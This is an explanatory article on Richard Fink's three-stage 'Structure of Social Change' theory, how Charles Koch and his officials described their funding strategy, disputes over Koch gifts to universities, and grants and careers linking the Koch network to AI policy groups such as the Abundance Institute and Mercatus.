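# Charles Koch's "Structure of Social Change" and his network's funding of AI policy

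## The three-stage theory and the organisations that use it

Charles Koch is an American businessman and one of the country's best-known political donors. Since 1967 he has led Koch Industries, one of the largest private companies in the United States. According to InfluenceWatch, in *Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation*, he and his late brother David founded and funded dozens of libertarian and right-leaning organisations, among them the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. Reporters usually use "Koch network" to mean the foundations, policy groups and advocacy groups that Koch and allied donors built or mainly fund. Most of these organisations now work under the name Stand Together.

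The Structure of Social Change is a theory of how funding three kinds of organisation turns ideas into public policy. Universities produce ideas, think tanks turn them into proposals, and citizen groups press for their adoption. Its author is Richard Fink, an economist who advised Koch for many years, taught at George Mason, became an executive vice president of Koch Industries and ran two of the Koch foundations. He published the theory as "From Ideas to Action" in the winter 1996 issue of *Philanthropy*, a magazine for donors. Readers sometimes credit it to Koch's book *Believe in People*, which came out 24 years later.

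In 2012 the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organisation based at George Mason, published a version of the essay online under Fink's name, with the title *The Structure of Social Change*. The institute also used the essay in its training materials, according to KochDocs, an archive that critics of Koch maintain. Koch's critics have done much to publicise the essay. Jane Mayer's *Dark Money* and several other books about the Kochs cite it.

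### Three claims on a donor's money

Fink starts with the problem of how grant-makers should choose among universities, think tanks and activist groups, which all ask for money and each claim to be the best place to put it.

Universities claim that change begins with them because they produce the big ideas. Fink accepts this, but reports critics' complaint that grants to universities may produce nothing tangible for years or even decades. Academics also write mostly for one another, in specialised language, so someone has to adapt their research before others can use it. Think tanks say that they work on current policy questions and supply ideas directly to Congress, the White House and the press. Fink objects that they produce more position papers than anyone could read, make proposals with no realistic plan for carrying them out, and tend to measure success in inches of press coverage.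 Activist groups say that they get results by rallying support. Fink writes that they are too far from the ideas and lose sight of the larger purpose, and that dealing with politicians and mixed coalitions can make them too ready to compromise.

He finds many of the arguments on both sides valid. He concludes that the three compete for funds and belittle one another even though their jobs depend on each other, so a donor who wants policy to change needs all of them.

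### Crusoe's net

Fink explains how the three fit together using the "structure of production", a concept from the Nobel laureate economist Friedrich Hayek that describes an economy as a chain of stages running from raw materials to consumer goods. Fink illustrates it with Robinson Crusoe, who at first catches fish with his bare hands and eats what he catches. A net would catch far more, but he cannot fish while he makes one, so he has to eat less for a while and save food to live on while he works. Once he has the net, he catches more, can save more, and can make more elaborate tools. A modern economy does this through a long series of businesses, and in Fink's reading of Hayek it produces more when the stages are well developed and well connected.

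Fink then applies this model of production to ideas. In the idea stage, the raw materials are abstract concepts and theories, which come mainly from university scholars. In the policy stage, think tanks turn these into solutions for particular problems, as a mill turns ore into steel. In the mobilisation stage, activist groups correspond to the businesses that package and distribute finished goods. They put proposals into terms that citizens can understand and act on, and they build coalitions to press for adoption.

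In a hypothetical example of the sequence, an economist publishes a mathematical paper arguing that when firms need a regulator's approval before every product launch, the biggest firms gain because they can best withstand the wait. The paper does not mention AI, and few people read it. Three years later, a think-tank fellow applies the argument to AI tools that read medical scans. She drafts a model bill that would let clinics use such tools without a new state permit, provided the maker carries insurance. Legislative staff read her proposal, but voters do not. An activist group then reduces it to a slogan about rural patients waiting on paperwork, finds nurses to testify, and recruits insurers as allies. The insurers want the required coverage doubled, and the group agrees. The bill has now moved some way from the economist's paper, which is the risk Fink sees in activist groups working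 far from the source of their ideas.

### Where the analogy strains

Crusoe knows by evening if his net has caught nothing. A manufacturer sees sales fall, and losses eventually force it to stop. A donor to a think tank has no such signal, because the think tank gives its papers away. If the scanning bill dies in committee, the donor cannot tell from that alone whether the economist was wrong, the bill was badly drafted, the campaign started too late, or the opposing lobby had more money. Passage would not show that the idea was good either, since bad ideas can become law. It is also unclear when to judge the results. Miller, Zinsmeister and May (2015), in *Agenda Setting*, a guide written for donors, warn that one year's victories become defeats the next, followed by comebacks and new setbacks. Fink mocks the counting of press clippings but proposes no better measure.

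Election results are the closest thing the network has to a profit-and-loss account. AFP Action, the election-spending arm of the network's activist organisation, Americans for Prosperity (AFP), reported $104.9 million in outside spending on the 2026 congressional races. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action, INC. (AFP Action)*, a tally of federal filings to 20 November, shows that only 2% of AFP Action's general-election money in 17 decided races had backed the winner. But a candidate's win or loss is little evidence of whether any particular policy idea was sound. Fink's essay leaves out election spending, as KochDocs points out.

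It is also unclear who the consumer is. Fink says it is the citizen, whose well-being the new policy should increase. In The Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Plan*, Sally Covington, who studied conservative donors for a philanthropy watchdog, recalled a 1995 talk in which he described the products as going to "citizen-consumers". But citizens don't pay for these products and can't switch to another supplier. Donors pay and can stop, so an organisation in this chain can survive for years by satisfying its funder while citizens ignore it. Michael Joyce of the Bradley Foundation, another conservative funder, replied to Covington that his foundation's projects succeeded because they matched what citizens already wanted. This is somewhat persuasive for the mobilisation stage, where a group with an unpopular cause will struggle to fill a hearing room. It is much less persuasive for the earlier stages,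 because hardly any citizens see the economist's paper.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from libertarians. Jeffrey Tucker, in Liberty Matters' *Does the Structure of Production Apply to Ideas?* (2015), argued that stages of production exist because goods are scarce and run out, whereas an idea can spread without limit once somebody has it. This objection seems to miss Fink's main point, because a donor pays for scholars' time, drafting skill and campaign staff, which are scarce even if ideas can be copied freely.

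Tucker's other argument is stronger. He compares an idea to a song sung to a crowd, whose spread he cannot trace as he could trace a watch passed from person to person. His counter-examples are the end of alcohol prohibition, which he attributes to mass disobedience, and the deregulation of the late 1970s, which Democrats led. The second is a poor choice because it fits Fink's theory fairly well. Alfred Kahn, who oversaw much of the airline deregulation, was an academic economist who had written a standard work on regulation. Max Borders, in FEE's *A Libertarian Heresy?* (2013), objected to the theory's linear sequence, arguing that people who put ideas into practice also generate new ones, so ideas move in every direction. He also doubted that a change in the law should count as the final product.

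Fink, not Hayek, extended the theory from goods to policy, so Hayek's authority does not settle whether it holds there. Hayek did write about how ideas reach politics, in an essay on intellectuals and socialism, but in FEE's *There Is No Structure of Production for Ideas* (2017) Tucker reads that essay as the history of one case. Fink offers a model but no data. He follows no policy through the three stages, gives no spending figures, and does not compare donors who fund the whole chain with donors who fund one link. He writes that the Koch Foundation finds the model helpful and invites other donors to consider it. The historian David Hart, who built a similar theory, agreed in Liberty Matters' *Forbidden Metaphors, Empiricism, and another Case Study* (2015) that how ideas influence policy is an empirical question.

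### Who sits where, and what the law allows

The Charles Koch Foundation belongs mainly to the idea stage. It is a private foundation, a charity with few funders, in this case chiefly Koch himself. It held $794 million in assets at the end of 2022. According to InfluenceWatch, it concentrates on universities but also funds think tanks. Stand Together Trust, formerly the Charles Koch Institute, is closer to the policy stage, since it describes its work as supporting applied research "that turns great ideas into practical solutions". Cato is a policy-stage organisation. Mercatus spans the two stages, since it is a university research centre that works on current policy.

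AFP is the largest body at the mobilisation stage and campaigns in all 50 states. Stand Together lists two specialised groups alongside it, Concerned Veterans for America and the LIBRE Initiative, which is for Latinos. AFP is an advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The separate AFP Foundation is a 501(c)(3) public charity, and AFP Action is a political committee that can give to campaigns and buy independent advertising.

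Each of these legal forms has a different rule on lobbying, which means pressing legislators, or urging the public to press them, to support or oppose legislation. A private foundation must pay a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it does not correct the spending in time (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). At those rates, the tax works much like a ban. A foundation may fund research without paying the tax. Under *Taxable expenditures*, guidance from the IRS, the federal tax agency, it may also fund discussion of a broad problem that Congress is considering, as long as the discussion does not address the merits of a specific bill. In the invented example, a foundation could fund the economist's paper without paying the tax, but not a leaflet urging a vote for the scanning bill.

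Under the general rule, a public charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its work, a test with no fixed number. Most charities can instead choose limits based on a sliding scale, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lays out. Under that scale, a think tank that spends $10 million a year on its charitable purposes could spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, and no charity, however large, could spend more than $1 million. A 501(c)(4) group has no such cap, and the IRS allows it to make lobbying its primary activity and to do some election work.

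Money can pass between these forms. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a private foundation that gives a public charity general support owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying, provided the foundation did not earmark it for that. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a grant for a single project may not exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a project costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, the foundation may give up to $400,000.

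These rules give any donor who wants to influence legislation a reason to set up separate organisations, whether or not he has read Fink. As Chung recounts, the Supreme Court noted in 1983 that a lobbying group could create a sister charity to receive tax-deductible gifts for its other work. AFP and the AFP Foundation fit that pattern. The fact that one donor funds three kinds of organisation is therefore poor evidence that he is following Fink's theory.

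### Four signs to look for

In any policy field, four signs would be better evidence: funding at every stage, people moving between stages, later stages using the work of earlier ones, and coordination among the stages.

Grant totals are the easiest evidence to find of whether a funder follows the three-stage theory, but they prove the least. Covington's 1997 report, *Moving a Public Policy Agenda*, examined twelve conservative foundations, three of them Koch foundations. Of the $210 million they gave to conservative causes from 1992 to 1994, $88.9 million went to academic programmes and $79.2 million to think tanks and advocacy groups. Covington concluded that the foundations had broadly followed a model like Fink's. Joyce, whose foundation was among the twelve, told her that she would not find a strategy at Bradley, only a vision. The totals can't settle this disagreement, because a donor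 who simply liked all three kinds of work would produce the same ones.

The careers of senior figures are somewhat better evidence of coordination. Fink taught at George Mason, co-founded Mercatus and helped set up AFP. Brian Hooks ran Mercatus before he took charge of both the Charles Koch Foundation and Stand Together. People who move like this take ideas and contacts with them. But in a small field of like-minded employers, staff would move among the same few organisations even if nobody planned it.

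Borrowed work is stronger evidence, and it partly answers Tucker's objection. Nobody can trace a song through a crowd, but a model bill may cite a paper, and an activist's testimony may repeat a clause from the bill. The source must predate the work that borrows from it, and it helps to know whether the same donor paid for both.

Organisations that share a funder and agree with one another form a production line only if they coordinate their work. Coordination would be shown by a planning memo, a grant agreement that named the next user of the research, or an official's statement that the network paid for a study so that its activists could campaign on it.

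## What Koch and his officials have said about the strategy

Koch was writing about how to change public policy two decades before Fink's essay appeared. On 27 April 1974 he addressed a seminar in Dallas that accompanied the annual board meeting of the Institute for Humane Studies, which he then chaired. Reason published the text as *Anti-Capitalism & Business*. Koch told his fellow businessmen that they could fight for free enterprise through education, the media, the courts and politics. He put education first, meaning scholarly research and training people to do it, and classed the other three as self-defence.

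Koch said businessmen had relied most on politics and got the least from it. He argued that politicians reflect what they think voters believe, and that "socialistic educational efforts" had shaped those beliefs over many years. He therefore thought donors should pay for people "whose influence on others produces a multiplier effect". On that reasoning, a gifted free-market scholar is a better investment than an advertising campaign. Koch proposed graduate fellowships, conferences, help with publishing scholarly books, and good opportunities for able students to work as teachers and researchers. He added that a businessman who funds education attracts less public criticism than one who goes into politics.

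In the speech, Koch explains his reasons for funding the idea stage, but his account differs from Fink's theory. Koch gives think tanks no role and treats education and political action as competing uses of the same money, a view Fink later tried to talk donors out of.

By 1978 Koch had decided that scholarship was not enough. That year he wrote an essay for the *Libertarian Review*, *The Business Community*, which criticized free-market businessmen who had given up on politics and wanted only to spread ideas. He agreed that ideas determine actions, but wrote that "they spread only through people. Which means we need a movement." He urged businessmen to fund the libertarian movement's educational and activist arms and to support the Libertarian Party, which he thought vital "even if it never elects anyone to major office".

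Koch divided this strategy into three parts, which don't match Fink's three stages. The first, relations with government, is advice to companies to stop asking for subsidies and never to ask for tighter regulation of a competitor. The second is education, mainly the training of a "libertarian cadre", because a shortage of talent had been his biggest problem in 15 years of spending. The third is political action, and none of the three corresponds to Fink's policy stage. But by 1978 Koch did share with Fink the belief that a donor should start with scholars and also pay for people to carry their ideas to the public.

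It is unclear which man influenced the other. In *Donor Intent of the Koch network* (2018), UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against Koch's funding of universities, dates Fink's model to the late 1970s. But the text it quotes comes from the published essay.

### The donor session and the professors' conference

Koch's two early texts were public. The most revealing later remarks come from recordings that his critics obtained or made.

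In 2014 the network held a donor session at Dana Point, California, titled "Leveraging Science and the Universities". Lauren Windsor of The Undercurrent, an online programme by liberal activists, obtained the audio, and Alderson Reporting Company transcribed it, according to KochDocs' *2014 Koch Freedom Partners Donor Summit Session on Funding Universities* (2019). The Undercurrent also gave the recording to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, which reported on it in *Koch brothers higher ed investments advance political goals*. The newsroom disclosed that it receives money from the foundations of George Soros, the best-known liberal counterpart to Koch.

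Kevin Gentry, a vice president of the Charles Koch Foundation, told the donors that the network was "fully integrated" and that the universities supplied a "talent pipeline". In the longer extracts that *Donor Intent of the Koch network* reproduces, he described graduates of the funded programmes going on to staff national and state think tanks and the state chapters of activist groups. Fink also wanted the stages to be well connected, but in his account ideas move between them rather than people. A network could run Gentry's pipeline for years without any professor's paper influencing a bill. Gentry also included "election capabilities", which Fink's essay leaves out.

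Other documents support the claim about people. The Center for Public Integrity found that the foundation had asked for the names and email addresses of students who took part in its classes, reading groups and clubs at the College of Charleston in South Carolina. The foundation said it wanted to tell students about opportunities there and at the Institute for Humane Studies. It preferred addresses "not ending in .edu", which still work after graduation, when a recruiter would need them.

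Brian Hooks, who had run Mercatus since 2005, came closer to Fink's theory. He told the donors that Mercatus scholars produced research "that groups in this network can rely on to advance economic freedom". He was describing the work of one stage as an input for others, but he did not say that the network commissioned a study so that its activists could campaign on it. He was also asking for money, which gave him a reason to make the network's parts sound better connected than they were.

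The transcript has gaps at important points. Hooks said that Mercatus had put out about 1,600 relevant studies that were "integrated, which means that groups in this network", but the transcriber marked the next words "inaudible". Another speaker called Mercatus critical to "a lot of publication", followed by a gap and then the word "policy". Sources disagree about who this speaker was. The Center for Public Integrity names Ryan Stowers, another foundation vice president, while UnKoch My Campus names Gentry.

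Other groups also used Mercatus research. The Center for Public Integrity found that American Encore, a political nonprofit with Koch support, mentioned Mercatus nearly a dozen times in a 67-page policy paper. Two congressional budget resolutions in 2015 cited a Mercatus estimate that the Obamacare health law would cut employment by up to 3%. Judging by the citation alone, that research went straight from a university centre to legislators, without work by activists in between. AFP greeted a Mercatus ranking of the states by writing that "yet another study has confirmed what we already knew". It was using the study to support a position it already held, which is contrary to Fink's sequence. In response to the wider criticism of Mercatus, Carrie Conko, one of its vice presidents, said that the centre's scholarship is independent and goes through rigorous peer review.

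Two years later, Charlie Ruger of the Charles Koch Foundation used the wording closest to Fink's. He was speaking to professors on 5 April 2016 at the annual conference of the Association of Private Enterprise Education, an academic group the foundation helps to fund. UnKoch My Campus recorded him and published extracts in *Exposing the Association of Private Enterprise Education (APEE)* (2016). Ruger said the foundation wanted to take research out of the academy and apply it across "an integrated structure of production for culture change". The new university centres might, for instance, arrange testimony to state legislatures. He said the foundation also brought along "a constellation of network organizations" to apply what came out of universities.

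Fink took the term "structure of production" from Hayek, and few people would use it by chance to describe a grant programme, so it is reasonable to infer that officials at the foundation still thought in Fink's terms 20 years after his essay. However, Ruger did not name Fink or his theory in the published extracts. UnKoch My Campus chose the extracts, cut material between the sentences and added the label "Structure of Social Change". Ruger also spoke of culture, which is wider than public policy.

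In *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism* (2016), the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Alexander Hertel-Fernandez traced how the organisations around both main parties had changed since 2000. They found that the Koch network coordinated wealthy funders, producers of ideas, issue advocates and groups that build a public following, and pulled the Republican Party to the right on economic questions. AFP was at the centre of their account, with paid directors in most states, many of whom had previously worked for Republicans. This outside research is better evidence of coordination than a fundraiser's speech. It also suggests that the network was more like a political party than a production line for ideas, since much of its strength lay in permanent staff and ties to politicians.

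### Who controls a university gift

Critics say that the network's gifts to universities serve political ends and give the donor control over academic work. In 1974 Koch advised businessmen to stop "financing our own destruction" and to support only university programmes that helped their companies or free enterprise in general. At a 1976 conference that Koch paid for, his aide George Pearson gave a paper on how to do that. Pearson argued that a donor who endows a professorship loses control once the first holder leaves, and he preferred to have an outside foundation make grants to chosen faculty members. This account comes from the historian Clayton Coppin, whom Koch's brother Bill hired during a family feud. *Donor Intent of the Koch network* quotes it at length.

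The best-documented dispute is over Florida State University. The Center for Public Integrity's *Koch foundation proposal to college* draws on 16 pages of documents, including a 2007 memo in which Bruce Benson, a libertarian who chaired the economics department, described the foundation's proposal to his colleagues. The foundation wanted the courses it paid for to fit its free-market outlook, and it wanted partial control over hiring. It also offered an extra $105,000 to keep Benson on as chairman. Benson told his colleagues that the money would not come unless the department agreed to hire professors who shared the foundation's views.

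Benson and the university confirmed that the documents were authentic, and Benson had asked the foundation's officials to check his account before he circulated it. The memo is therefore good evidence of what the foundation asked for, but not of what it got. Benson told the Center for Public Integrity that the memo reflected an early stage of talks, that the two sides soon dropped the idea of helping to pay his salary, and that the money played no part in his staying on. The university did not accept the initial conditions, but the agreement it signed in 2008 called for an advisory board to consult the foundation when choosing the professors to be paid with foundation money. The two sides revised that agreement in 2013 to make clear, the university said, that hiring followed the university's own rules.

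Later statements suggest that the foundation found a simpler way to influence universities. Ruger told the 2016 conference that the foundation paid its grants a year at a time, and that if a university used the money for something else, "the next check isn't coming". Stephan Gohmann, who ran a Koch-funded centre at the University of Louisville, liked this arrangement because it kept administrators from diverting the money, and said it made the university "more beholden". The University of Kentucky Senate's *Background Concerns about Koch Foundation Support* (2016) describes an agreement that let the foundation withdraw any or all of its funding at 15 days' notice.

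Howard Wall, who directed a centre at Lindenwood University in Missouri, gave a milder account at the same conference. He said the funder did not tell him what to do from day to day, as long as he fulfilled the broad mission. He also said the foundation had rejected his original title for the talk. Ruger interrupted, to laughter, to say it had done so in a way "totally consistent with faculty governance and academic freedom".

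Ruger made the same defence seriously, saying that the foundation's giving rested on academic freedom, faculty governance and donor intent, and that these did not conflict. He accused UnKoch My Campus of using open-records laws to bully professors. The foundation said in a statement of principles, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, that scholars make the best discoveries when they can work "without interference". Some conservatives and libertarians go further and regard the gifts as a needed counterweight on campuses that lean left. Other donors also give universities grants that match their politics. Soros, who favours tighter rules on campaign money, gave Fordham University $200,000 in 2013 to study the role of money in democracy.

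The foundation's reply addresses interference after a scholar is funded, but the critics' better evidence concerns how scholars are chosen. A donor who picks scholars whose views he already shares, and who can decline to renew their funding each year, rarely needs to interfere with their findings. The scholars may all be doing honest work, but the mix of research that reaches the think tanks will still reflect what the donor was willing to fund. Gentry and Ruger more or less conceded that the funding had political ends when they described the uses they had in mind, from staffing activist groups to legislative testimony. Their descriptions are evidence of the donor's purpose, but they don't show that any particular paper was wrong.

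### *Believe in People*

Koch and Hooks published *Believe in People* in November 2020. The three-stage theory was Fink's long before then, and when Koch and Hooks explain the book in public, they describe something other than that theory.

In an interview published as City Journal's *Believe in People*, Hooks said the book describes four institutions that people rely on: education, communities, business and public policy. The company magazine, from Koch Companies (2020), lists government in place of public policy. These institutions are areas of life in which change should happen, whereas Fink's stages are the steps an idea passes through to become policy. Hooks also listed the book's three main ideas: everyone has something to contribute, bottom-up solutions tend to work better than uniform top-down ones, and people should "unite with anyone to do right".

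His example was the Family Independence Initiative, an anti-poverty group from Oakland, California, that puts four or five poor families together and gives them about $3,500 over two years. The families advise one another and help with things like babysitting and home repairs. Hooks said that incomes rise by about 27% on average over the two years, but he did not say how families outside the programme fared in that time. He said that the people closest to a problem tend to know best how to solve it.

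That is hard to fit into Fink's model, in which scholars supply the raw material and citizens receive it last. Koch told the same interviewer that a person with a PhD isn't smarter than everybody else and shouldn't tell them how to live. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charles Koch's Book Urges Bottom-Up Approach to Philanthropy*, he and Hooks accuse professional philanthropy of a "tyranny of experts". The two approaches can coexist, since a donor could use Fink's stages in public policy, one of the four institutions, while funding neighbourhood groups elsewhere. In a talk that appears as the Federalist Society's *Book Review* (2021), Hooks said that work on foundational ideas is important, but that practice is "at least as important". Koch also still holds his older view of ideas. He recalled hearing Hayek say in the early 1960s that communism had to be fought as an intellectual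 error, and said that this had stayed with him.

Koch's admission that his years of partisan politics were a mistake drew most of the press attention. "Boy, did we screw up!" he wrote, in a passage quoted by Belkin (2020), in *Charles Koch Says His Partisanship Was a Mistake*. He told City Journal that the network had backed politicians who, on balance, were not moving the country towards the free society he wanted, because they supported trade barriers and favours for particular businesses. In future it would judge candidates on policy and ignore the party label. This explanation was narrower than the retreat from politics that some readers saw in his admission. It was also less of a change of mind than it sounded, because in his 1978 essay he had already called the Republicans the party of business in the worst sense, for much the same reasons.

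When the interviewer asked whether the network would now stay out of politics, Hooks answered, "No. No. No. Not at all." He said Stand Together would keep working on public policy and would build coalitions with anyone who supported a good bill. He gave the example of the First Step Act, a 2018 federal criminal-justice law that the network had helped pass with allies from both parties. Donations still favored Republicans. Belkin reported that Koch Industries' political committee and employees gave $2.8 million to Republican candidates and $221,000 to Democrats in the 2020 election cycle.

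A new edition of *Believe in People* came out on 24 March 2026 with a new preface and a foreword by Martin Luther King III, according to its distributor, Simon & Schuster. The distributor presents it as a book for the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. Neither that description nor the matching one from Forefront Books mentions the three stages or AI.

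## Grants and careers in AI policy

In 2024 Stand Together Trust gave about $132 million to more than 200 organisations in the United States, and it described none of those grants as being for AI. Stand Together Trust's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for the year, gives the purpose of most of them as "General Operating", which lets recipients spend the money on any of their charitable work. The only entry that mentions AI is a $4.5 million investment in Trust Ventures AI Fund, a partnership in Austin, Texas, of which the trust owned 99.8%. The investment appears to be in AI businesses rather than policy work.

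The case that the Koch network funds AI policy therefore rests mainly on general support for groups that also work on AI. Groups can use this unrestricted money to pay for AI work, but counting all of it as AI funding leads to odd results. In the same year, the trust gave general support to the RAND Corporation ($400,000), the Center for Democracy & Technology ($220,000) and the Brookings Institution ($50,000), which all study AI but which few people would call libertarian campaigners.

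Other donors do make grants specifically for AI policy. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that counts advanced AI among the risks it works on. Its *Foundation for American Innovation* announces $552,500 for the right-leaning technology think tank of that name (FAI), for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". Open Philanthropy made that grant in June 2023 and recommended another $423,500 in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024).

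The Koch network's best-known gift to a university centre that now works on AI dates from 2017, when the Charles Koch Foundation's *USU Expands Huntsman Scholar Program, Launches Center for Growth and Opportunity* announced a joint gift of $50 million with the Huntsman Foundation to Utah State University. Each foundation gave half, according to *Koch Foundation to fund new research institution at USU* in The Utah Statesman, the student newspaper.

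| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Stand Together Trust | 2024 | $5,720,600 | General operating |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | Stand Together Trust | 2024 | $395,318 | "KAP" |
| TechFreedom | Stand Together Trust | 2024 | $280,000 | General operating |
| R Street Institute | Stand Together Trust | 2024 | $215,908 | General operating |
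| Mercatus Center | Stand Together Trust | 2024 | $71,730 | General operating |
| Utah State University | Charles Koch Foundation | 2017 | $25 million | New centre for economic research and student engagement |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $552,500 | AI safety policy research and advocacy |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $423,500 | The same, as a final "exit grant" |

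### Utah State, Mercatus and the Cosmos Institute

The gift to Utah State launched the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which belongs to the idea stage. Koch's part was half of the $50 million in the headline, and the Huntsman Foundation reserved the other half for a scholar programme for business undergraduates. Utah State University's *USU Huntsman School of Business Receives $50 Million Gift* called the joint gift the largest in the school's history. A blog summary by ISB, an Indian business school, adds that the donors would pay over ten years and that Koch's half would create six faculty posts.

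Fink said universities need patient spending, and paying for professors over a decade fits that description. But it is poor evidence of a plan for AI. The foundation said the centre would study "today's most pressing issues", and in 2017 few state legislators were writing AI bills. AI became part of the work later, under Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist. He led the centre's research on how regulation helps or hinders innovation, focusing on competition policy and technologies such as AI, according to a speaker's biography, BBB National Programs' *Neil Chilson*.

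The trust's 2024 grant to the centre is labelled "KAP", which the tax return does not explain. It probably stands for the Koch Associate Program, which InfluenceWatch describes as placing young right-leaning professionals in think tanks and advocacy groups, with grants to help cover their salaries. If so, the money has more to do with the "talent pipeline" that Kevin Gentry described to donors than with research. One reason for doubt is that the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, received $993,354 under the same label, a large sum for subsidising junior salaries.

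Critics dispute whether the Utah centre belongs at the idea stage. Center for Biological Diversity's *$25 Million Koch-funded Think Tank at Utah State University Targets Public Lands* summarises a report that the environmental group produced with UnKoch My Campus. The report argued that the centre had taken over the work of Strata Policy, a Koch-funded advocacy group in the same town, and was giving that work the credibility of a public university. The complaint concerned public lands, but if it is right, a think tank's work moved into a university, which is the reverse of Fink's sequence.

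The Charles Koch Foundation's general answer, in *Who We Support*, is that its partners "call the shots". It also publishes the agreements for its major multi-year university gifts, so outsiders can check some of the conditions on that money. They cannot check the conditions on the think-tank grants, because each grant appears only as a line in a tax return.

Mercatus received only $71,730 from the trust in 2024. The George Mason University Foundation received another $92,463 in two grants, but it raises money for the whole university, so none of that can safely be counted as support for Mercatus. The trust's figure is also a poor measure of Koch's backing for the centre, because the Charles Koch Foundation is the network's main funder of university work. The foundation paid out about $64 million in grants in 2024, according to its *Form 990-PF* (2025). DeSmog, a climate news outlet critical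 of Koch, reports in *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* that Mercatus has received millions from the foundation over the years, but does not say how much of that money, if any, paid for work on AI.

The Cosmos Institute is a newer nonprofit that trains technologists in philosophy and gives grants for AI projects. It provided founding support for the Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford and endowed the professorship held by the lab's head, the philosopher Philipp Koralus. The University of Oxford says in *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab* that the lab will turn concepts such as reason, decentralisation and human autonomy into open-source software. Cosmos wants to reach programmers, so even a successful lab might produce nothing that a think tank could put in a bill.

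Cosmos's known link to the Koch network is Brian Hooks. The online bookseller Tertulia lists him on the institute's board in an author biography for the 2026 edition of *Believe in People*. That biography is the only evidence for the seat. It is probably reliable, since authors or publishers usually supply such text, but it is weaker evidence than a filing or a list of directors from Cosmos itself.

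Hooks's board seat gives him a say in how Cosmos is run, but it does not show that any Koch money went there. The biography also lists him on the boards of Mercatus, the Institute for Humane Studies, the Reason Foundation and the Economic Policy Innovation Center. Stand Together Trust gave money to all four in 2024 but reported no grant to Cosmos. It also did not send money directly to Oxford that year, since its only reported foreign grant-making was $80,000 in the region covering Canada and Mexico.

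The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, is a less direct link. The trust gave it $6.1 million in 2024, again for general operations. In May 2025, FIRE and Cosmos launched a $1 million programme for open-source AI projects that promote truth-seeking, with typical awards of $1,000 to $10,000 (FIRE, 2025). FIRE named a company, Prime Intellect, as the source of the computing credits and did not mention Koch. A large unrestricted grant makes it easier for a group to start new projects, but so does FIRE's other income.

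### Four think tanks

At the policy stage, the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, received $5.7 million. This was the fourth-largest grant on the trust's list and about 80 times what Mercatus received. In March 2025 the institute's head of AI policy, Chilson, and its energy policy lead, Josh Smith, advised the White House on its planned AI Action Plan. They stated in *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith 2025) that the views were their own and not necessarily the institute's. The institute works on energy as well as AI, so the grant alone doesn't show how much of the money went to AI.

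The trust gave much less to TechFreedom and R Street. Together with Abundance, Mercatus and the Utah centre, they received about $6.7 million, or 5% of the trust's domestic grants that year. The VELA Education Fund alone received $7.9 million. Even if the five groups had spent all of their grant money on AI, AI would have been a minor part of the trust's giving.

The trust also gave $745,504 to the AFP Foundation, so in 2024 it funded groups at all three of Fink's stages. This only weakly meets the first of the four signs, funding at every stage, because the return does not show that any of the money was for AI work.

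Of the four think tanks, FAI's funding from the network is the hardest to confirm. DeSmog names Stand Together Trust among its supporters but gives no year or amount, and FAI does not appear on the trust's 2024 list. The claim may still be correct, since FAI could have received a grant in another year. The trust gave away $142.4 million in 2023, and its *Form 990* for 2022 shows another $114.8 million.

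FAI's documented AI funding came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $976,000 in total because it wanted AI to be safer. This makes it harder to see FAI as part of a Koch production line. Open Philanthropy worries about the dangers of AI and the Koch network mostly worries about regulation, yet both would have funded FAI's work. Open Philanthropy's second payment was an exit grant, which a funder makes when it is ending its support. Its departure may have left other donors with more influence. Open Philanthropy's notice gave no reason for leaving. It also described the exit grant as "operational support", so even a grant with a stated AI purpose can be partly general funding.

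These groups may also agree with the network because they already shared its beliefs. A free-market think tank would probably be wary of new AI rules whoever funded it, and that outlook is presumably why the trust likes it. Better evidence of influence would be a group that changed its position after a grant, or that took up AI because a donor asked it to. The grant records contain no such case. They do suggest that the network influences the scale of these groups' work, since a $5.7 million grant can determine how many analysts a think tank employs without changing their views.

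### Two careers

Chilson's career is better evidence of a connected network than most of the grants are. According to International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*, he was an attorney adviser and then acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection and competition agency. He then worked for the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together. Stand Together's *Neil Chilson* says he led its technology policy and the related grant-making. According to *About Neil* (2025), a biography for a House hearing, he moved from there to the Utah State centre and then to the Abundance Institute.

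A man who once helped direct the network's technology grants later worked for two organisations that it funds, both in Logan, Utah. He moved from the idea stage to the policy stage, which fits Fink's model, and for a time he held posts at both organisations. With that history, he could carry a line of research from the centre to the institute without a written plan.

A Senate Rules Committee biography says that Chilson "guided technology policy-related grantmaking", but neither it nor the other biographies name the grants. There is no evidence that he funded his own future employers. The small number of like-minded employers could also explain his career path.

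DeSmog reports that Dean Ball was a fellow at Mercatus before he became an AI adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There he was "intimately involved in the drafting" of the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025. He then became a senior fellow at FAI. By this account, a scholar from a Koch-funded centre helped write national AI policy, which is close to the best result a donor to the idea stage could expect.

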